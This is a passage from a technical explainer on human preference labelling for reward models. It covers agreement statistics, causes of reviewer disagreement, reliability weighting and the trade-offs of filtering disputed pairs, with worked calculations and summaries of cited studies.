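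AC1 is more stable, but it can make a weak check look strong. The reviewers with an AC1 of 0.76 never rejected the same label. In *Multi-SFT*, Baiamonte, Zeinalipour and colleagues (2026) used AC2, a version for graded scales, because most of their instruction–answer pairs received good ratings. For each dataset in each language, two reviewers judged a sample of 50 or 60 pairs, and AC2 was at least 0.87 every time. In one German sample both reviewers passed every item, and AC2 was 1. This is good evidence that the sample was clean, but it can't show whether the two would have noticed the same faults, since neither reported any.

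The simplest way to measure whether reviewers recognise the same faults is to calculate their agreement on rejections alone. This is twice the number of items both reviewers rejected, divided by the total number of rejections from both. In the worked example where each reviewer rejected ten labels, the result is 0 out of 20. With five shared rejections it would be 10 out of 20, or 50%. In *PairPref*, one reviewer made three negative judgements about whether the requests were natural and answerable, the other made six, and none coincided. Nine rejections are too few to estimate how well the reviewers recognise such faults, but they are enough to show that the 97.75% agreement is little evidence of it.

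A team that needs a better estimate can add pairs with known faults, such as deliberately reversed labels. Both verdicts then become common enough for kappa to be useful. The team should report agreement on these pairs separately, because planted faults may be easier to notice than natural ones.

A good report also gives the number of items that both reviewers accepted, the number both rejected, and the number each rejected alone. Readers can then calculate raw agreement, kappa and AC1 themselves. The counts should use the verdicts reviewers gave before discussing their disagreements, since agreement after a discussion mostly measures whether the discussion succeeded. *PairPref* and *Move Fast and Mend Things* both use verdicts from before the discussion.

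Agreement figures also need a margin of uncertainty. *PairPref* estimated one for its 99.25% agreement by repeatedly resampling the 200 pairs and recalculating the figure, which gave an interval from 98.25% to 100%. The researchers resampled whole pairs instead of single situations because two situations from the same pair are not independent.

A paper could also truthfully report different agreement rates for the same judgments, depending on whether it counts individual replies or complete sets of replies. When the *PairPref* reviewers marked which of four candidate replies were acceptable, they agreed on 87.72% of the individual replies but on the complete set of acceptable replies in only 62.0% of situations.

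### Reference values and why they can't be ranked

Lyu and colleagues report 67.0% agreement for HREF. Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) report nearly 80% for *TaP*, a project that generates preference pairs automatically. Their reviewers were three doctoral students, all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, who judged 300 pairs of Chinese answers.

| Source | Reviewers and options | What the figure compares | Agreement |
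|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues | Four online workers per pair; two answers or a tie | One reviewer with the most common verdict of the other three | 67.0% |
| Jin and colleagues | Three doctoral students; two answers or a tie | Two reviewers with each other | 76.67%, 78.67% and 80.00% |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Three experts per pair; two reports and no tie | Two reviewers with each other | 71.4% |

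The doctoral students did not necessarily judge more reliably than the online workers. For HREF, the researchers compared each of the four verdicts on a pair with the most common verdict among the other three, then averaged the results. This leave-one-out agreement is usually higher than agreement between two individuals, because one person's mistake has less effect on the most common of three verdicts. If every pair were equally hard and nobody chose a tie, a leave-one-out rate of 67.0% would correspond to about 62% agreement between two people. The two rates would be the same, however, if some pairs were obvious and the rest were toss-ups.

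The options reviewers are given also affect how often they would agree by guessing. Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time, but if a tie is a third, equally likely choice, they agree a third of the time. In HREF, where ties were rare, picking one of the two answers at random matched the reviewers' most common verdict in 48.2% of cases.

Agreement also depends on the instructions. HREF's human agreement ranged from 59.5% for open questions to 74.3% for reasoning over numerical data. That range of about 15 points exceeds the gap of about 11 points between HREF's overall rate and the doctoral students' average. In the study of research reports, Fleiss' kappa was 0.503 for law and regulation and 0.348 for the arts. A dataset with more factual questions can therefore have higher agreement even if its reviewers are no better.

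Jin and colleagues give 60% to 75% as the usual range of agreement in earlier work, citing 2022 papers from Anthropic and OpenAI and the paper on UltraFeedback. This range is useful as history but not as a target for a new project, because it combines several designs and the answers came from older models. Those pairs may have been easier or harder to separate than current ones. A better comparison is an earlier round of the same project that used the same questions, options and kind of instruction.

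An AI judge can match a person's verdicts more often than another person does, so human agreement is not an upper limit on its accuracy, though researchers sometimes treat it as one. The study of research reports, for example, describes its 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on its labels. But if each expert independently gives a pair's usual verdict 83% of the time, two experts will agree on about 71% of pairs, while a model that always gives the usual verdict will match a single expert on 83%. HREF's best combination of automatic methods scored 69.4% on the same measure that gave 67.0% for people. James also cites research that advises against using agreement as an upper limit.

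### Agreement with one's own earlier judgement

Two reviewers may disagree because they have different standards, or because each reviewer's own verdicts vary from one reading to the next. A team can tell these causes apart by showing a reviewer some of the same pairs again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this with ten people after three days. The answers in those pairs were based on the participants' own questions to ChatGPT, and some used their personal information.

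| First choice | Same answer preferred after three days | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If people match their own earlier choices only 68% of the time, we shouldn't expect two people with identical tastes to agree much more often. So a similar level of agreement between reviewers would not prove that their standards differ.

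The rate for slight preferences is further above chance than it looks, because a change from "slightly better" to "about the same" also counted as a failure, so random answers would score below 50%. But with only 29 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 75%. The 15-point gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be chance, especially as all 75 comparisons came from only ten people. People may well be less consistent about small differences, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers still relied on the result and tested their models only on the 291 pairs with a strong preference.

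A reviewer who remembers the earlier choice may simply repeat it, which makes the self-agreement rate too high. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* reduced this risk by waiting a substantial time and reversing the order of the answers. The reversal also reveals reviewers who habitually pick the same side, since their preferred answer will change. The study also checked attention by including pairs of identical answers, and reviewers gave these the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 judgements. In a preference check, reviewers should mark identical answers as equally good.

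### Why agreement doesn't prove that a label is right

Agreement shows that reviewers are consistent, which statisticians call reliability. James stresses that it doesn't establish validity, which is whether reviewers are measuring what the team wanted to measure. If a guideline required reviewers always to choose the longer answer, for example, they would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would be useless.

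Two reviewers might both believe that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases. If each pair contained that explanation and the correct one, in random order, their raw agreement would be 100% and their kappa would be 1, but every label would be wrong.

Shared mistakes can raise agreement between reviewers while making the labels they agree on less accurate. Suppose two reviewers are each right on 90% of pairs and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 82% of pairs, and about 99% of the labels they agree on are correct. Now suppose each is still right on 90% of pairs, but they have the same misconceptions and so make the same mistakes. They agree on every pair, but only 90% of those labels are correct.

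Agreement between reviewers is also different from their agreement with the proposed label. The *PairPref* reviewers had 99.25% agreement with each other about when a preference applied, and they agreed that the original label was backwards for 16 of the 200 pairs. Their agreement with each other would have been just as high if they had confirmed every label or reversed every one.

Showing that the labels are correct requires evidence beyond the reviewers' agreement, such as how many pairs each reviewer gets right when an expert has already established the answers.

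## Deciding what a disagreement means

Measuring agreement shows a team which pairs its reviewers disagree on. Some disagreements come from careless clicks, which the team should correct. Others involve no mistake, because sensible people can want different things. The file records both kinds in the same way, so someone has to find the cause before deciding what to do with the pair.

### Four causes and their signs

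Suppose two reviewers compare the two correct Moon answers, and the first prefers the plain answer while the second prefers the technical one. The second reviewer may have clicked the wrong button. If the instruction had left out the child's age, the two might have imagined different readers. They might also agree that the reader is seven but have different values, because one wants the child to understand at once and the other wants the child to meet new words. Or one of them may have had no view and made up a judgement because the form required one.

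| Cause | When the item is repeated | Reasons given | Where the splits occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | The verdict changes, and the reviewer recognises the mistake | "I misread it" | Scattered |
| Unclear instruction or rubric | The verdict usually holds | Reviewers describe different tasks | On particular instructions or criteria |
| Taste or values | The verdict holds | Reviewers describe the same task but rank its aims differently | The same people take the same side on many items |
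| Judgement made up on the spot | The verdict changes, often with the wording or order | Vague, or different each time | On items that give little basis for a preference |

Giving reviewers the same item again shows which of their verdicts are stable, but it doesn't show whether a disagreement comes from an unclear rubric or a difference in values. To determine that, the team needs to know the reviewers' reasons.

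### A short diagnostic procedure

1. **Repeat some items.** Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each reviewer's items, with at least 20 others in between and 15 to 20 repeats per reviewer. In their example, 500 repeats at 50 cents each add $250 to a $5,000 budget. This will expose someone who answers at random, but not much more. A reviewer who matches 16 of 20 earlier verdicts could have a true rate anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

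2. **Ask for reasons.** Each reviewer writes a sentence about the disputed pair before learning what the other chose. A reviewer who knows about the disagreement may start defending a verdict instead of explaining it.

3. **Compare reviewers across items.** For each reviewer, a script counts how often the longer, plainer or more cautious answer won. A reviewer who picks the plain answer in 80% of style pairs probably has a taste for plain writing. The script also counts splits per instruction and per criterion, since a cluster points to bad wording.

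4. **Adjudicate a sample.** Someone who didn't judge the pairs reads about 50 splits with the reasons and a reliable source, and assigns each a cause. If 20 of the 50 turn out to be slips, slips could plausibly account for 28% to 54% of all splits, which is precise enough to show whether they are a major problem. A second person should assign causes independently, because this is itself a judgement on which people disagree.

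### How often taste is the cause

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classified the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four people compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers turned the scores into preferences. They counted a pair as divergent if reviewers preferred different answers and at least one preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were divergent.

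The researchers drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement from 100 divergent pairs in each dataset. A pair could have several causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 new pairs from each dataset, and their agreement was moderate, with Cohen's kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
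| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals (four separate causes) | 4% to 20% each | 0% to 4% each |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences, not reviewers' mistakes. The splits often involve length and format, but the researchers inferred the causes from the answers and didn't ask the people who had judged them. A wrong click leaves no trace in the answers, so if one answer was longer, the researchers would probably classify the split as a disagreement about length. Not every split in the table is a matter of taste, either. About a fifth involved an instruction that someone could have rewritten, and up to a quarter involved an error that someone could have checked.

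### Answers without a preference behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers work hard to combine reviewers' preferences without checking that reviewers have any. They draw on survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave essentially random answers, which suggested that many had no opinion to report. Later psychologists showed that people also construct preferences while answering, from whatever stands out at that moment. On this view, a rating can reflect no attitude at all, a preference made up on the spot, a measurement failure (such as a misread scale), or a genuine preference. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences between a clearly good answer and a clearly bad one, but they are concerned about judgements of harm, neutrality or emotional support.

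They looked for evidence in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale, and found 44 cases where one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as having no attitude behind them, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures and 1 as a genuine but unsettled view. In one case, a person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the other.

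These proportions describe only ratings already known to be inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification is also partly circular. It depended on whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, and the researchers decided that nobody could about a greeting, so every inconsistent rating of a greeting or similar exchange was counted as a non-attitude. But the person who scored "Hello" three times may have been reacting to the rest of the conversation.

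The researchers also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. It includes three pairs of requests that the researchers considered equivalent apart from their wording. The same person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases, ranging from 5% to 24% depending on the pair. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

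In the paper, leaving out inconsistent reviewers reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of requests. The researchers found this by simulating votes by panels of five, with a rating of 50 as the threshold for "harmful". To measure consistency, they grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm, and divided the variance of each reviewer's ratings within a theme by the variance expected for random sets of that reviewer's ratings. The more consistent half of the reviewers rated harm 13.2 points higher on average.

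This is good evidence that the choice of reviewers can change the labels, but weak evidence that the new labels are better. A theme can include both mild and extreme requests, so a reviewer who carefully tells them apart may count as inconsistent. The filter also removed half the reviewers rather than just a few bad ones. In the appendix, the majority verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half voted and for 11 when only the less consistent half did, so some reversals come simply from changing the panel. The appendix also doesn't give the total used to calculate the 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody knows yet whether such filtering improves a reward model.

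The researchers report that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, so inattention alone doesn't seem to explain them. Age, education, politics and psychological measures explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a team can't avoid the problem by recruiting a particular kind of person.

### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Reviewers can also be quite consistent and still disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers from four language models to invented messages about mental health. After practising with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, they scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors. For each factor, the researchers calculated the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores due to differences between the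 answers rather than to the reviewers or chance. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and they treat anything below 0.40 as poor.

Agreement was lowest for boundaries, meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another spread the scores across 3, 4 and 5, and the stricter colleague gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that this person scored 4. Interviews showed that the strict psychiatrist gave high scores only if the answer explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional, while the lenient one was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

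Jafari and colleagues regard this as a clash of clinical philosophies that more training or adjudication can't resolve. They fear that long discussion would produce conformity, and they quote one of the psychiatrists: "There's no blood test for a good response." Their explanation of why the experts differed is persuasive, but a developer could still specify in the rubric whether an answer must include a statement that it comes from an AI. That rule would replace a hidden difference in values with an open decision by the developer, which reviewers could apply consistently, though it wouldn't show which psychiatrist was right.

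Some evidence suggests that a tighter rubric helps raters agree. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, practising clinicians reached an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 on simulated conversations. *VERA-MH* had narrowed the rubric's questions and used earlier answers to determine which questions came next. The conversations, clinicians and measures all differed from those in the psychiatrist study, so the gap between the two results can't be attributed to the rubric alone.

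If most of the answers were similar in quality, even small differences between reviewers would make up much of the variation in scores, which could also explain the low correlations. Reviewers disagreed only slightly more about answers on suicidal thoughts than about those on attention deficit disorder, with average deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 of a scale point. The paper also describes the harm scales inconsistently. It first gives 5 as the best score on every factor, then treats high harm scores as a sign of greater harm and of one psychiatrist's strictness. If the first description is correct, that psychiatrist was the most lenient about harm. Each person rated each answer only once, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from psychiatrists' own ratings varying from day to day.

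### A proposed audit for reviewers' state

A cause may also affect all reviewers at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that sustained stress or distress changes what reviewers reward. For example, someone who has spent weeks labelling violent material might start to favour answers that offer immediate emotional comfort. This is a hypothesis, which the paper does not demonstrate. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less covers people who compare answers.

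The statistical part of their argument is sound. More labels will average out the effects of reviewers' bad days if those effects are independent and push verdicts in no particular direction, but not if the same working conditions push everyone the same way. Suppose 40% of rested reviewers and 60% of distressed ones prefer the more comforting of two answers, and half the labels come from each group. The average settles at 50% however many labels the team collects. As with any shared error, agreement checks may not reveal the problem.

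Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for traces of reviewers' fatigue or distress in publicly available models by measuring features such as how early and how strongly an answer validates the user's feelings. They offer five testable predictions and note that testing some of them would require companies' private data. Such traces would be hard to interpret, since a model can be effusive for many reasons. A team with its own reviewers can test more directly by recording working hours and the material each person saw earlier, then placing repeated pairs at the beginning and end of shifts. A drift in the same direction across reviewers would be evidence of fatigue or distress, provided that the order of the repeats varies.

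### What to do with a disputed pair

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the label | A slip, or an error someone can check | The adjudicator makes the same mistake |
| Rewrite the instruction or rubric, then review again | Reviewers understood the task differently | Paying for two reviews |
| Drop the pair | Nobody has a stable verdict, or both answers are bad | Losing hard but useful pairs |
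| Keep it as a tie | Reviewers see no meaningful difference | Some training methods can't use ties |
| Keep the split as a graded label | A stable difference in taste or values | A small panel measures the split poorly |
| Weight reviewers by reliability | Some reviewers make many more mistakes than others | Silencing someone who is right |

How much it costs to drop disputed pairs depends on the filter and the training method, which the next section takes up.

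A graded label records the share of reviewers who preferred each answer. If three of four chose the plain Moon answer, the training loss becomes

$$-0.75 \log \sigma(r_{\text{plain}} - r_{\text{technical}}) - 0.25 \log \sigma(r_{\text{technical}} - r_{\text{plain}})$$

For this pair alone, the best gap between the scores is log 3, or about 1.1, by the same calculation as for partly reversed labels. With a majority label, there is no best gap, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. A tie gives each response a weight of 0.5. Four verdicts are too few for a precise estimate of a wider population's preferences, since three out of four is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 95%.

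Graded labels also treat two different situations alike. The best gap is zero both when everyone finds two answers equally good and when half the reviewers strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues found that a standard reward model couldn't tell contested pairs from agreed ones, even when they trained it on every individual verdict instead of the majority. On MultiPref, the chance that the model ranked a random contested pair as more contested than a random agreed one was 0.46 with majority labels and 0.44 with individual verdicts, where guessing gives 0.50.

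Their alternative gives each answer a range of scores, described by a mean and a variance, so the difference between two answers' scores also has a range. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. If the average difference is zero and the standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts 68% ties and very few strong preferences. With a standard deviation of 2, it predicts 20% ties and 23% strong preferences in each direction. The researchers trained the model to match the reviewers' actual verdicts. It predicted preferences as accurately as before and detected contested pairs with a score of 0.62, which is an improvement but still far from reliable.

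### Weighting reviewers and ranking preferences

Reliability weighting keeps all the verdicts but gives some more weight. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, by Huang, Zong and colleagues, describes a version called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which estimates how reliable each reviewer is and infers the most probable true label for each pair. During training, it gives more influence to pairs on which reviewers largely agree. The researchers report better results than with widely used methods, including DPO, which treats a narrow majority and a unanimous verdict identically.

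The estimates can work like this classic calculation, although their exact formula may differ. The program starts with majority labels, measures how often each reviewer matches them, recalculates the labels with more weight for reviewers who matched more often, and repeats until the results barely change. If mistakes are independent, a reviewer who is right with probability *p* gets a weight of log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A reviewer who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, which slightly outweighs five reviewers who are each right 60% of the time and get 0.41.

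This works only if there is a true label and the majority usually finds it. If two of three reviewers believe that the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, the program will lower the weight of the third, who is right. Including pairs with answers an expert has already checked prevents this, because the program can measure reliability against those answers instead of the majority's labels. No such answers exist for matters of taste. This kind of program would rate the strict psychiatrist as unreliable, even though the psychiatrist applies one standard almost every time.

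Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, use disagreement and other clues to estimate how strong a preference is, without deciding who is right. One possible clue is response time, since people often choose faster when their preference is strong. Some people are faster in general, so the method compares times only within a group, such as the pairs judged by one reviewer. It ranks these from the strongest preference to the weakest and adds an imaginary item with a fixed score of zero at the bottom. If *s* is the score gap between the preferred and the other answer, the model assigns the ranking a probability of

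$$\prod_{j=1}^{n} \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j} + e^{s_{j+1}} + \dots + e^{s_n} + 1}$$

Training raises this probability. The 1 in each denominator comes from the imaginary item, and it pushes every gap above zero, so the preferred answer scores higher.

Suppose a reviewer made one fast choice and one slow one. A model with gaps of 2 for the fast choice and 0.5 for the slow one gives the ranking a probability of 0.46. A model with those gaps swapped gives it a probability of only 0.14. The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss would be the same for both models, because both score the chosen answers higher, with the same two gaps. When a group contains only one pair, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry probability, so a team can include pairs that have no clue to how strong the preference was.

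In simulations with artificial response times, Kaufmann and colleagues matched the accuracy of ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data. They also report gains for language models when they used agreement among reviewers to judge how firm a preference was. Response time is a riskier measure with paid reviewers, because a very fast verdict may mean a firm preference, a careless click or help from a chatbot.

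### Noise to remove or views to keep

Huang and colleagues treat inconsistent feedback as mostly noise. They argue that a model forced to fit conflicting labels learns accidental patterns in who judged which pair. Ghafouri and colleagues partly support this view, because a team that keeps every verdict also keeps those that reflect no preference.

The opposing argument is that a filter can't distinguish a mistake from an unpopular opinion. Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice that affects patients, since the average of a strict and a lenient psychiatrist's judgments may match no actual approach to care. Majority voting can also reduce a minority preference below its share among reviewers. If 20% of reviewers prefer technical explanations, the technical answer wins about 10% of the time with three random reviewers per pair and about 6% with five, so adding reviewers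 makes the minority's preference rarer in the labels.

Much of this dispute goes away once the two sides specify whether the question is one of fact or preference. An informed panel would outvote a reviewer who thinks the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases, and the team should correct that reviewer's label. On a question of style or risk preference, being outvoted is not evidence of error. A team can reasonably remove reviewers for failing items with known answers or for giving inconsistent verdicts on repeated items, but not for disagreeing with the majority. Even then, removing them can change more than the team intends. In PluriHarms, the reviewers whom the consistency filter removed were also more permissive, so a team using it to clean its data would have unintentionally made its policy on harm stricter. The team should compare the labels with and without the removed reviewers before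 accepting the result.

How to treat a disagreement also depends on what the data is for. Zhang and colleagues want reward models to represent split opinions, but they recommend removing contested items from tests of general ability. The AI judge they studied picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's contested pairs, about as often as when people agreed. This penalises a model for a defensible choice, such as asking what an unclear instruction means. For training, Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they begin and storing their ratings under that approach. A developer can then choose an approach for a particular use, such as a crisis line, though with a general chatbot there is often no way to know which approach the next user needs.

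## Choosing how strictly to filter

A team that drops every disputed pair gets cleaner labels but fewer of them. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a wrong label harms the trained model compared with a missing one.

### What a noisy pair is worth

Treat each label as a vote of +1 or −1 on something the model has to learn, such as whether children are better served by plain wording. Suppose each pair carries only a weak signal, so that error-free votes would average 0.1. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, the average shrinks to 0.1 × (1 − 2*e*), because each wrong vote cancels a right one. The average of *n* votes also varies by chance, by about 1/√*n*, and the errors hardly change that. What the model can learn depends on the signal relative to this chance variation. To get the same ratio from error-free labels, a team would need only

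$$n_{\text{eff}} = n(1-2e)^2$$

pairs. With 10% of labels wrong, a dataset is worth 64% of its size. With 20% wrong it is worth 36%, and with half wrong it is worth nothing.

For 10,000 pairs and reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another, the formula gives 10,000 × 0.6² = 3,600 with one label per pair. If two reviewers judge every pair, both are right on 64% and both are wrong on 4%. Keeping only the pairs they agree on leaves 6,800, of which 94.1% have the right label, and the formula gives about 5,300.

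| Design for 10,000 pairs | Judgements | Pairs kept | Labels right | Worth in error-free pairs | Worth per 10,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10,000 | 10,000 | 80.0% | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Two reviewers, agreed pairs only | 20,000 | 6,800 | 94.1% | 5,300 | 2,650 |
| Three reviewers, unanimous pairs only | 30,000 | 5,200 | 98.5% | 4,900 | 1,630 |
| Three reviewers, majority label | 30,000 | 10,000 | 89.6% | 6,300 | 2,090 |
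| Two reviewers, a third settles splits | 23,200 | 10,000 | 89.6% | 6,300 | 2,700 |

Requiring a third reviewer to agree with the first two makes the dataset worse, even though almost all the remaining labels are right. The pairs it removes are two-to-one splits, where the majority label is still right 80% of the time, as often as a single reviewer's. But a split between two equally good reviewers gives no evidence about which answer is better, so dropping that pair loses nothing.

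The last column shows the results for a fixed budget of 10,000 judgements. Double review covers only 5,000 pairs and yields about 2,650, well short of the 3,600 from single labels. If new pairs are free, a second judgement on an old pair never adds more in this model than a first judgement on a new one. But if preparing a pair costs more than about 1.1 judgements, double review is the better use of money at 80% accuracy. HREF paid 80 cents a judgement, which would put that threshold at 90 cents a pair. Sampling two answers from a model will usually cost less than this, and having an expert correct a pair by hand will cost far more.

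The calculation also covers validation, where the first label already exists. Suppose 80% of the existing labels are right. If a reviewer judges all 10,000 pairs without seeing those labels and the team drops the mismatches, the set's worth rises from 3,600 to 5,300. Judging 10,000 new pairs instead would have added 3,600. Validating a training set therefore makes most sense when good new pairs are scarce or expensive.

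The same formula also gives a rule for what to drop. A group's margin is the share of its labels that are right minus the share that are wrong. Removing a small group of pairs helps only if its margin is less than half that of the whole dataset. If 90% of the dataset's labels are right, its margin is 80 points, so a group is worth dropping when fewer than 70% of its labels are right. Many disputed pairs will meet this fairly low threshold and are worth keeping.

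### Where the calculation fails

Double review helps less when reviewers share misconceptions. With two equally accurate reviewers, the worth of the pairs after filtering equals their worth before filtering divided by the share the reviewers agree on, so 3,600 / 0.68 gives the 5,300 above. If both reviewers always get the same 10% of pairs wrong but still average 80% accuracy overall, they agree on 82% of pairs, and the worth after filtering is only about 4,400. Even that estimate is too high, because the formula assumes that errors cancel out, while shared errors all push the model in the same direction.

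Pairs also differ in difficulty. If reviewers are right on 95% of the easy half of a dataset and 65% of the hard half, the average is still 80%, but two reviewers now agree on 7,250 of 10,000 pairs, and only 38% of those come from the hard half. If five reviewers had to agree, that share would fall to 14%. The formula treats every pair as equally instructive, so it doesn't account for the loss of hard pairs.

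Finally, the formula assumes a weak signal, so it leaves out the extra damage that reversed labels do on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Filtering is therefore more valuable than the formula implies.

### Experiments in which noise did little harm

An early experiment suggested that reward models tolerate many wrong labels. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, swapped the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs from four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. With 30% of the labels swapped, the models kept 79% to 95% of their best accuracy on held-out pairs.

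By the formula, those swaps are equivalent to losing 84% of the dataset. The two results are consistent because accuracy depends only weakly on the amount of data. Shen and colleagues cite an earlier summarization project in which doubling the dataset raised accuracy by about 1.1%. Cutting a dataset to 16% of its size amounts to 2.6 halvings, which at that rate would lower accuracy by about 3 points.

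The retained share also understates the loss, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that keeps 79% of an accuracy of 70% falls to 55%, only 5 points above guessing instead of 20. Shen and colleagues found that as they swapped more labels, the models' estimated probability that the chosen answer was better drifted towards 50%, a change that accuracy doesn't measure. Random swaps probably do less harm than natural errors, which tend to be biased in one direction.

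*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) compares filtered and unfiltered human labels more directly. It describes how Meta developed chatbots that play user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Three reviewers judged which reply was more engaging in each of a sample of pairs from real use. The researchers built three training sets from these verdicts. One held only the unanimous pairs, one held every verdict, including contradictory ones, and one held each pair once, with a verdict drawn at random from the three. They trained reward models on each set and tested them on two sets of held-out pairs, one with random single labels and one with unanimous labels. Some of the models scored each reply alone, and others read both replies together.

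| Training labels | Scores replies alone: single-label test | Scores replies alone: unanimous test | Reads both: single-label test | Reads both: unanimous test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All verdicts | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random verdict per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

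On the unanimous test, the three ways of choosing labels score within 0.8 points of one another. Checking whether a pair is unanimous takes three judgements, while a randomly chosen reviewer's verdict takes only one, so the strict filter tripled the cost of labelling for almost no gain. The formula would have predicted a similar result. For reviewers who are right 80% of the time, a unanimous set is worth about 1.4 times as much as single labels on the same pairs, which is less than half a doubling and adds perhaps half a point of accuracy.

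The choice of test labels mattered more. Training improved the models that score each reply on its own by about 4 points on the unanimous test, but two of the three didn't improve on the single-label test. Nie and colleagues conclude that single labels are too noisy for testing, though the models that read both replies gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on them. They also warn that these results concern engagement, which is a matter of taste, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement. In the same project, they kept only examples on which several reviewers agreed for deciding when a chatbot should add a picture without being asked.

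### Experiments in which filtering helped

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) had three to five people compare each pair on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. The researchers kept the three most similar verdicts, averaged them and rounded the result. They dropped a pair if those three verdicts spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. For example, verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3 reduce to −1, 2 and 3, which span four points. They also dropped pairs whose average rounded to zero, such as −1, −1 and 1, which made up 22%. This left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the total.

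Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after the first rule and to 0.878 after the second. This increase is not evidence that the labels became more accurate, because discarding verdicts that disagree would raise kappa even if the reviewers had answered at random.

Training results provide better evidence. A 70-billion-parameter reward model trained on the filtered pairs scored 93.7% on RewardBench, a public test with 2,985 comparisons. The score was 92.7% when the researchers put back the pairs with widely spread verdicts, and 92.3% when they also used all the verdicts instead of the three most similar. A one-point drop from adding so few pairs is larger than the formula would suggest. However, the researchers chose each model's best version by its RewardBench score, so part of the difference may be luck. Leaving out the 22% of pairs with an average of zero did no harm, because the loss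 used for the best model multiplies each pair's effect by the strength of the preference. In a separate comparison, this weighting raised the score from 91.5% to 92.7% without removing any more pairs.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, used a reward model as the filter. They trained it on HH-RLHF, scored both answers in every pair, and ranked the pairs by the size of the gap between the scores. They then trained new reward models on the top 40% to 90% of pairs, and used those to train language models. For comparison, they repeated the process with random samples of equal size. They used GPT-4 to judge how often the final models' answers beat the chosen answers in the test data.

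| Language model | All pairs | Best random sample | Best filtered set | Share kept by best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLaMA 3B | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% | 40% |
| Llama 2 7B | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% | 60% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% | 50% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained with DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% | 60% |

The filtered sets scored 6 to 11 points higher than the random samples. Both columns show the best result from several sizes, which inflates the scores in both equally. For Mistral, discarding 40% of the data at random appeared to help by 4.5 points, which shows how large a difference chance and selection can produce in this kind of test.

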